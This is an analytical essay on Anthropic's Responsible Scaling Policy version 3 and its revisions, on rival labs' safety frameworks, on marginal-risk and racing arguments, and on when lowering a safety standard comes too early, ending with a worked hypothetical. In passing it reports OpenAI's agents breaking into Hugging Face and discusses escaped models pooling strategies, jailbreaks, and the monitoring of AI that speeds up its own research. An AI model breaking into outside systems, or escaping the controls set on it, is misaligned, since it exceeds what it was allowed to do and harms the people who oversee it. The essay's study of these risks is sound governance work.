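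Version 3 separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The difference is largest for AI that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. For such AI, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even a state-backed thief, or the company's own chief executive, couldn't use the model to cause a catastrophe, and be able to argue that the model is unlikely to cause one by itself. Security would probably have to reach about SL4.

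Anthropic promises to fund ambitious security research, keep central records of all critical AI development, and use AI to search those records for threats from both people and models. It also promises to assess its models' alignment systematically, improve its search for ways around its safeguards, and report on the results. It says it "cannot commit to following" its recommendations to the industry "unilaterally", but it promises to keep its existing ASL-3 protections, or equally strong ones, whatever its rivals do.

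A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for this work, which Anthropic grades itself on but doesn't treat as hard commitments. Karnofsky thinks people work harder towards an ambitious goal they can reach, just as a runner may do better by trying for a personal best than for a world record. Anthropic has met some of the goals. It launched its security projects by April, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it completed another goal on 6 October, nearly three months early. That goal required a system at least as good at finding ways past Anthropic's chemical and biological weapons filters as all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic chooses whether to set demanding goals like this one or much easier ones, such as launching a project without requiring it to succeed.

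Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months on its public models and its riskier internal ones, explaining why it thinks their benefits justify the risks. Anthropic may conclude that the industry's overall risk is high but go ahead partly because rivals would create much of that risk anyway. In that case, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to alert the public and governments. If this argument is a major factor in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

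Outside review of a Risk Report is compulsory in only two cases. The first is when the trust requires it, which it has been able to do for any report since April, although the results may stay private. Otherwise, Anthropic must arrange a review only if the report covers a "highly capable" model (one that has crossed the automated-research threshold) and its redactions prevent public readers from judging the conclusions. In this second case, the reviewers see an almost unredacted version and can publish their criticisms. Anthropic decides what to redact and whether a model has crossed the threshold, although the trust can also declare a report significantly redacted.

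### When Anthropic would still delay

An appendix on competitors lists two situations in which Anthropic will delay a highly capable model. The table compares these situations with a plain reading of the previous policy, for a model that reaches the automated-research threshold before its safeguards are ready.

| Anthropic's situation | Version 2, from October 2024 | Version 3, from February 2026 |
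|---|---|---|
| **Clear evidence that no rival is close** | Pause until the required safeguards are ready | Delay until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| **Strong evidence that all close rivals are careful** | Pause until the required safeguards are ready | Delay until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
| **A close rival lacks equivalent safeguards** | May lower its own requirements | No commitment to delay |
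| **Not enough evidence to tell** | Pause until the required safeguards are ready | Use its best judgment |

The third row barely changed, although it describes the race that Anthropic used to justify the rewrite. The most important change is in the last row, because companies keep their best models and many of their safeguards secret, and Anthropic expects that it often won't know which situation it is in. Anthropic can now go ahead unless it has evidence about its rivals that requires it to stop, where previously it first needed evidence that a rival was careless. Williams and Freund similarly observe that the old policy started from strong safeguards and allowed Anthropic to weaken them, while the new one starts lower and adds more if rivals do or if Anthropic has a clear lead.

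The second row will rarely apply if there are several competitors. If four competitors each have an independent 80% chance of being careful, the chance that all four are careful is only 41%, and Anthropic would also need strong evidence that they are. The first row depends on how many months count as a "significant lead", which Anthropic doesn't specify.

Anthropic also promises that if a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it. It won't necessarily delay anything in the meantime. Since April, the appendix has also stated that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in situations not listed there. Anthropic was already free to pause, and the sentence doesn't require it to do so.

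### What other companies' frameworks allow

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy, and their frameworks also take rivals' conduct into account. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has produced a dangerously capable system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

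Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and said that whether Google adopted them might depend on whether other organisations did. Anthropic moved closer to this position a year later, but it also listed steps it would take even if other companies did not.

OpenAI's clause is the strictest of the three. Anthropic's 2024 exception applied as soon as a rival was on track to pass a threshold, but OpenAI's requires confirmation that the rival has already passed it. OpenAI must also stay safer than the rival. Two companies that both follow this rule can't keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other, because the second can't go below the first. But if the rival has almost no safeguards, the rule requires little. The main constraint is then the limit on overall risk, and OpenAI judges for itself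 whether it has met that limit.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Karnofsky points out that Anthropic always reserved the right to revise its Responsible Scaling Policy. He concedes that people could easily get the impression that the company had bound itself to pause, and he holds Anthropic responsible for that. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz says the rewrite abandons many commitments, including one not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. He asks to what extent Anthropic broke its promises and whether it benefited from people's reactions to them.

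There is some evidence that Anthropic benefited from its pause commitment. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, discussing *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalled that Anthropic employees had almost always described the policy as an explicit commitment that people should hold the company to. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because it was known for some responsible practice. He doesn't name the pause commitment, but it was among the company's best-known promises. Changing the commitment openly is better than quietly breaking it, but that doesn't help anyone who took a job at Anthropic or softened their criticism because they believed the original version.

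Williams and Freund, who assessed the rewrite for GovAI's blog, disliked it at first but came to see it more favourably. They compare three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and relied on the exception, which would have given it a reason to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could have dropped the promise, explained why, and reported more. They prefer the third, partly because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

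They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a believable warning, whereas a report that finds the risk unacceptable but defends the release will attract much less attention. They also worry that other companies will weaken their commitments without adding any reports. They would have liked more unconditional promises, such as minimum staffing for the roadmap's goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability level. Neither would be much of a burden even in a close race, so competition doesn't explain why Anthropic left them out.

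The critics argued that if no company can be careful alone, Anthropic should press much harder for regulation. Their criticism of its lobbying has been somewhat weaker since November, when Amodei proposed a law with compulsory risk assessments, audits, evaluators inside AI companies, and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. This proposal is closer to what the argument behind version 3 requires, although it came nine months later.

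### Three kinds of change

Supporters and critics of the rewrite often argue about different changes, because it made several at once. One way to separate the changes is to compare what the old and new wording would allow, given the same model and the same rivals. If Anthropic may now do something it previously had to avoid, the standard is lower. If Anthropic could already do it but now says so plainly, the standard is the same but more honestly stated. If Anthropic has replaced a fixed requirement with a judgment, the rule is more flexible, and nobody can know whether the standard has fallen until Anthropic applies it.

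| Change | Date | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| **ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders** | May 2025 | Lower standard |
| **Anthropic states prominently that it won't meet some standards alone** | February 2026 | More honest statement |
| **No automatic pause when evidence about rivals is unclear** | February 2026 | Lower standard |
| **No required safety case when AI can replace an entry-level researcher** | February 2026 | Lower standard |
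| **Strong arguments replace lists of controls for future models** | February 2026 | More flexible rule |
| **The trust can demand outside review and must approve the reviewers** | April 2026 | Higher standard |

Karnofsky's defence is strongest on honesty and flexibility. If no company was ever going to pause alone, admitting it changes little, and a list of controls written years in advance may turn out to be wrong. But the lower standards need a separate defence. Anthropic could have dropped its promise to pause alone and still required itself to make a detailed safety case once AI could replace a junior researcher, because writing one takes staff time but doesn't require halting training.

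One of the smaller revisions since February came in May, when Anthropic changed its threshold for new biological weapons in two ways. The threshold now includes attacks about as damaging as COVID-19, where it had previously required far worse, so it is easier to reach. But the model now has to be able to replace one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, whereas before it only had to give significant help, which probably makes the threshold harder to reach.

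Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, also narrowed the automated-research threshold. If overall progress is steady or slowing, Anthropic won't treat the threshold as crossed on grounds of speed, even if AI has made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. For example, if progress without AI would have fallen to half its old rate and AI doubles it, the overall pace is unchanged and the threshold isn't met. The change fits Anthropic's aim of detecting runaway progress, but people could come to depend heavily on AI to do research without crossing the threshold.

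The same version requires Anthropic to disclose when it redacts a public report, which helps outsiders. Inside the company, Anthropic now has to share the completely unredacted report with at least 200 employees, whereas version 3.0 promised it to all regular-clearance staff. Anthropic said some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. Anthropic (2026) still listed 3.4 as the current version on 2 December.

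### The first test

In a stock-market filing on 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the automated-research threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that in the previous version of the filing, the company had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

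The evidence was ambiguous, as Anthropic had complained such evidence tends to be. The threshold requires AI progress to be twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much to the research. METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had been 1.97 times as fast by mid-July, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold hadn't been crossed by then. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) interprets METR's later assessment as showing that the threshold had been crossed before Anthropic's announcement. Outsiders can't easily settle this because Anthropic's redactions kept METR from sharing the company's forecasts for future models.

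The announcement also exposed a gap in the policy. The policy automatically requires outside review only when a particular model crosses the threshold, but Anthropic had judged its progress as a whole. A day earlier, it had concluded, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that both judgments can be true. If they are, Anthropic could meet the threshold as a company without having to submit its next Risk Report for review, unless the trust requested it. Anthropic said it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied.

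According to Karnofsky, the old policy would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down if a model crossed the equivalent threshold. Under version 3.4, crossing it mainly commits the company to the programme of security work, monitoring and reports. But Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. This supports Karnofsky's view that a company without a binding promise may still act cautiously. The pause is a much smaller step than the old policy envisaged, because that policy covered training as well as release. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely.

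## Judging whether a standard is being lowered too early

Every plan for a bad world eventually requires someone to decide that the ideal standard is out of reach and adopt a lesser one, as Anthropic did in its rewrite. That decision is made too early if the ideal was still attainable or if a smaller reduction would have been enough.

### Why people lower standards

People tend to stop working towards a standard they can't reach. Karnofsky describes this happening at Anthropic in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The company's ASL-3 rules set the difficult but possible goal of making its models resist "jailbreaks" (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) when users wanted help with chemical or biological weapons. Departments with other priorities had to cooperate, for instance by running filters on live products and dealing with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked.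 Karnofsky believes Anthropic wouldn't have achieved the same resistance without something like its policy.

When staff prepared for the next level, by contrast, the goals felt "daunting and abstract" and the urgency disappeared. Staff could pursue long shots, or improve security gradually and hope the requirements didn't apply soon. This is a firsthand account, but it covers only one company and comes from the person who led the rewrite.

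An ambitious standard can also take effort away from easier measures. Karnofsky worries that concentrating on preventing the theft of model weights may have led Anthropic to neglect many small, dull security fixes that would have helped against a wide range of attacks.

Neither argument requires a company to do anything dangerous. It could set a reachable goal, make the dull repairs and still refuse to use a model it couldn't show to be safe. To justify using the model anyway, it would also have to argue that a careful developer who stops will leave the field to less careful ones.

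### If a careful company stops

Suppose a careful company's model has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, its rivals' models together have a 15% chance, and the two risks are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then

1 − (0.95 × 0.85) = 19.25%.

If the company stops and its rivals carry on as before, total risk falls from 19.25% to 15%. The company's marginal risk is therefore 4.25 percentage points, and stopping lowers total risk unless the rivals' risk would then rise above 19.25%.

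| Rivals' risk after the company stops | Change in total risk |
|---|---|
| **12%, because they feel less pressure to hurry** | Down 7.25 points |
| **15%, as before** | Down 4.25 points |
| **19.25%** | None |
| **25%, because nobody sets them an example** | Up 5.75 points |

If the company's risk is *c* and its rivals' is *r*, stopping makes things worse only when the rivals' risk rises by more than *c* × (1 − *r*). The company has to show that its departure would raise its rivals' risk by more than a quarter of its current level. Pointing out that somebody worse will build the model isn't enough, because the 15% already includes that.

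Amodei argues that Anthropic's presence reduces the risk from the whole industry, because other companies copy its safety methods and have to match its good practices to attract staff. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic for some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then nearly always become more interested in the practice. But he also admits that being ahead speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's strategy therefore encourages its rivals to race to superintelligence as well as to improve their safety. Both effects are plausible, and nobody has measured which is larger.

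*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives some idea of how rival companies might respond if one slows down. It presents an economic model of three identical companies that each choose how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Arriving early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three. When they race, each uses 50% of its computing power this way, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If one company cuts its share almost to zero, the other two cut theirs to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%.

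About 14 of those 18 points come from having one fewer company racing, and the rest come from the others slowing down. If all three followed the same rule, the risk would fall to 6%, so one company acting alone achieves only about a quarter of the possible reduction. But restraint by one company still reduces the risk, which counts against the idea that it is useless or harmful.

The numbers are illustrative, and the rivals' reaction depends on the size of the prize relative to the rest of each company's value. If the prize were smaller, they would respond to a little restraint by speeding up. The companies in Gan's model are also equally careful, so it can't show what happens when the most careful one leaves. Anyone making that argument still needs evidence about particular rivals.

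The assumption of independence is also doubtful. *marginal risk is bs* points out that developers all use similar technology, so their models may fail for the same reasons. If the careful company's model would cause a catastrophe only in cases where a rival's would anyway, its marginal risk is zero, and stopping would do harm if it made the rivals even slightly worse. GovAI describes a possibility with the opposite implication, that several escaped models might exchange code and strategies and do more damage together than separately.

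The marginal-risk argument also fails to limit total risk when every company uses it. If five companies each accept an independent 5% risk, the total is 22.6%. Each can truthfully say that the total would still be about 18.5% without it, so it adds only about 4 points. All five therefore go ahead, and even though none of them is careless, the total risk is higher than in the first example.

The effect is stronger when the risks are larger. One reader of *marginal risk is bs* imagined three developers, each with an 80% chance of building a superintelligence and a 90% chance of getting its alignment wrong. The first to succeed decides everyone's fate. The chance of doom is 89.3% with all three developers and 86.4% with only two, so each could claim that it adds less than three percentage points to the risk.

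Other industries rarely accept this excuse. GovAI finds it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety standards because a competitor had killed more people. It also describes a worker who develops cancer after working at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Some courts would hold every mine responsible, even though no single mine could have prevented the cancer by taking precautions. These analogies are about responsibility and can't show whether stopping would reduce the risk from AI, but they suggest that a company relying on the argument is asking for an unusual exemption.

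### Expecting a race

People who plan for a bad world may help bring it about. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows how this could happen. In the paper's model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate. Whenever the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge, a disaster becomes possible that would permanently end both firms' profits.

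If the danger is low, the two firms can't sustain a joint slowdown, and if it is high, racing at full speed is no longer stable. At levels in between, both racing and restraint are stable, meaning that neither firm would gain by changing course alone. Whether the firms race then depends on what they expect each other to do, so somebody who convinces both that a race is inevitable could cause one.

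Events in 2026 suggest how wrong such expectations can be. In February, Karnofsky wrote that it wasn't plausible for the rest of the industry to slow down along with Anthropic. By late July, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Altman, a leading supporter of fast development, was saying "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower progress. Fudenberg and Koh report that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported the idea, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter calling for international work on the tools needed to slow progress.

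So far, though, the support has produced little restraint. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan notes that the accord is voluntary and sets no limit on speed. Someone who doubted in February that the companies would slow down together was wrong about what their leaders would say, but the companies have not yet slowed down together.

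The main reply is that preparing for a race is different from predicting one. A safety team can build a monitor for a racing company without telling anyone that racing is inevitable, and rivals who never hear of the plan can't react to it. If the danger is low enough that racing is the only stable outcome, hopeful talk won't change that.

This objection rests mostly on theory, though one year's events also suggest it may be right. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that such theoretical models apply to real companies only under certain conditions, and that researchers have to establish the effects of competition in each setting. Nobody seems to have measured whether pessimistic planning changes what developers do. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress for a while. People who worry about creating a race might therefore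 do more good by making companies reveal their progress than by avoiding pessimistic plans.

### Asking for less

A stated fallback can also weaken a negotiator. Suppose a safety team wants a pause that would reduce the risk by 8 points but would settle for a monitor that would reduce it by 2. If managers know this, they will probably offer the monitor. If the team refuses to settle, it might get either the pause or nothing. Holding out is better on average when the chance of getting the pause is above 25%. With only a year left, the team may not get to negotiate again.

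The same thing could happen between companies and governments. Williams and Freund note that company safety frameworks were a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Karnofsky had hoped for something like this, with voluntary standards becoming the minimum for regulation if political will proved strong. A company that lowers its standard may therefore lower the starting point for the next law.

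Small requests don't always rule out larger ones later. Until this year, Anthropic mostly asked governments for measures such as transparency laws, limits on chip exports and data about AI's effect on jobs. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Amodei admitted these weren't enough but said they "felt like all that was possible". He then asked for compulsory testing by outsiders and for government power to block dangerous models. But nobody knows what governments would have agreed to in 2024 if the company had asked for more.

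The link from company frameworks to laws is documented, but the claim that a fallback reduces what people finally get rests mainly on an analogy with ordinary bargaining. The analogy works best when the fallback and the original demand are alternatives. But a team can often ask for a monitor immediately and keep asking for a pause, as long as it never describes the monitor as a substitute for the pause.

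### Small exceptions

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how small exceptions became normal before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986. Rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets were supposed to keep hot gas from escaping. Gas had damaged the seals on several earlier flights, although the design did not allow for any damage. But each shuttle returned safely, so engineers and managers began to treat the damage as an acceptable risk, and later accepted worse damage. Then NASA launched Challenger on an unusually cold morning, a seal failed, and all seven people on board died.

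Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". The people involved mostly followed the rules and didn't think they were being reckless, because each decision differed only slightly from the one before.

When a company openly lowers a standard, critics can object, as they did in Anthropic's case. This openness helps, but it doesn't rule out drift. NASA also discussed the damaged seals in formal reviews and wrote down its reasons for flying. Written reasons protect people only if somebody compares them with the original standard rather than with the last exception.

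Vaughan's account is good evidence about NASA but only an analogy for AI companies, which face rivals and haven't had a comparable disaster. Two closer examples are the UK AI Security Institute's failure to reconsider internet access as models improved, and the spread of comparisons with rivals, which began as an emergency clause in Anthropic's 2023 policy. By October 2025, GovAI had found that at least 6 of 13 published frameworks took competitors' models into account in some way. Google DeepMind removed one such sentence in September 2025, so standards can also rise.

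### Who gains from the argument

A company that wants to go ahead stands to gain a lot of money from an argument for doing so. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public while Amodei was proposing how to regulate the industry, and asks whether AI companies should be allowed to police themselves at all.

People can profit from a conclusion and still be right about it. Amodei says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead to do what it thought was right. People can also suspect the motives behind arguments for slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government efforts to slow AI could mainly protect the companies already in front. If both racing and slowing down could make Anthropic richer, we can't judge from its motives which is safer.

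The conflict of interest is real, but we can usually only guess how it affects any particular decision. The best direct evidence is the pressure Karnofsky felt over Anthropic's thresholds. He used it to argue for a more flexible policy, but it is at least as good a reason to have somebody else decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

### Five checks

None of these objections shows that a company should never lower a standard, but together they suggest what it should have to do first.

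1. Keep the ideal standard published beside the fallback. Everyone can then see how far apart they are, and legislators can copy the better one. Anthropic's recommendations to the industry are a version of this.

2. Name the evidence that would justify the change, and the people who will judge it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined 12 companies' frameworks and found many commitments too vague for outsiders to tell whether the companies had kept them. If the reason is a careless rival, the evidence has to cover what the rival's model can do, how good its safeguards are, and whether lowering one's own would increase the total risk. GovAI explains that all three are very hard to establish, since companies struggle to assess even their own models. The judges should not be people who gain from the answer.

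3. State the remaining risk. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* invites companies that consider the risk acceptable to put numbers on that belief in public. In 2023, METR advised any company that continued because of its rivals to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Karnofsky would now tone down that language, because the evidence is seldom so clear. A range would solve that problem, since "between 1% and 10%" admits the uncertainty without hiding the danger. Better emergency plans are no reason to leave the figure out, as they can make people complacent.

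4. Set conditions for restoring the standard, including a date when the exception ends unless the judges renew it. Without a date, people who want the old standard back have to win a new argument, while everybody else can simply do nothing.

5. Ask whether the same reasoning would justify a further step down. "Our rivals will cause most of the risk anyway" has no natural limit, because a company's marginal risk shrinks as its rivals get worse. "The review takes six months and we have four" justifies an exception of two months. Yudkowsky's warning that people rarely stop at one convenient assumption applies here too.

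### One decision from start to finish

Suppose a company, Tarn, has promised not to use a new model for AI research until outside reviewers put its risk of causing a catastrophe at 1% or less. A model is ready on 1 March, and the review will take six months. Tarn's managers want to start using the model immediately, with monitoring. They put its risk at 5% and their rivals' at 15%. They argue that Tarn would add only 4.25 percentage points to the total risk of a catastrophe, and that a careless rival two months behind will take the lead if Tarn waits.

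Tarn's directors first agree to keep the 1% standard on the company's website and to post a notice beside it if Tarn ever stops meeting it. They then ask an outside assessor, who owns no Tarn shares, to check the managers' claims. The assessor confirms that the review will take six months, but thinks the nearest rival is four months behind. Nobody can tell how careful the rival is, because it has published little about its safeguards. The directors decide that a lack of information about a rival isn't evidence that it is careless.

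Next they compare the remaining risk under three options, assuming that the risks are independent and that a model that passes the review has a risk of exactly 1%.

| Option | Tarn's risk | Total risk if rivals stay at 15% | Option is better than waiting only if waiting raises rivals' risk above |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Use the model fully now** | 5% | 19.25% | 18.4% |
| **Use it only offline, on a short list of tasks** | 2% | 16.7% | 15.9% |
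| **Wait for the review** | 1% | 15.85% | – |

The managers can't explain why waiting a few months would add 3.4 points to the rivals' risk, so the case for full use fails. Their reasoning also fails the last check. If the rivals' risk were 50%, a Tarn model with a 10% risk would add only 5 points, hardly more than Tarn's present model adds now. By the same argument, Tarn could double its own risk as the rivals' risk rose.

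Limited use is easier to defend, since it would be justified if waiting made the rivals only about 0.9 points more dangerous. But in March, Tarn can still wait four months and be level with its nearest rival, so lowering the standard now would be too early. The directors decide that limited use may begin only if the assessor confirms that a rival has an equally capable model and still thinks waiting would make the rivals that much more dangerous. Permission will end on 31 August, when the review is due.

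On 25 June, a rival announces such a model and says it will cut its safety tests short unless it keeps its lead. The assessor confirms both conditions. Tarn posts the notice, including its 2% estimate and the end date, and starts limited use. At the end of August, the reviewers put the risk of full use at 3%, three times the standard.

The managers ask for another exception. They can't reuse the old reason, because the reviewers have finished and found the model too dangerous for the use the managers wanted. Under the directors' rule, even limited use stops that day. To propose a new exception, the managers have to give the assessor new evidence and compare the new risk with 1%, not the 2% that Tarn accepted over the summer. The directors could still overrule the assessor and continue using the model. If they did, Tarn's staff, its rivals and the government would know which promise Tarn had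 broken and how much risk it had decided to accept.
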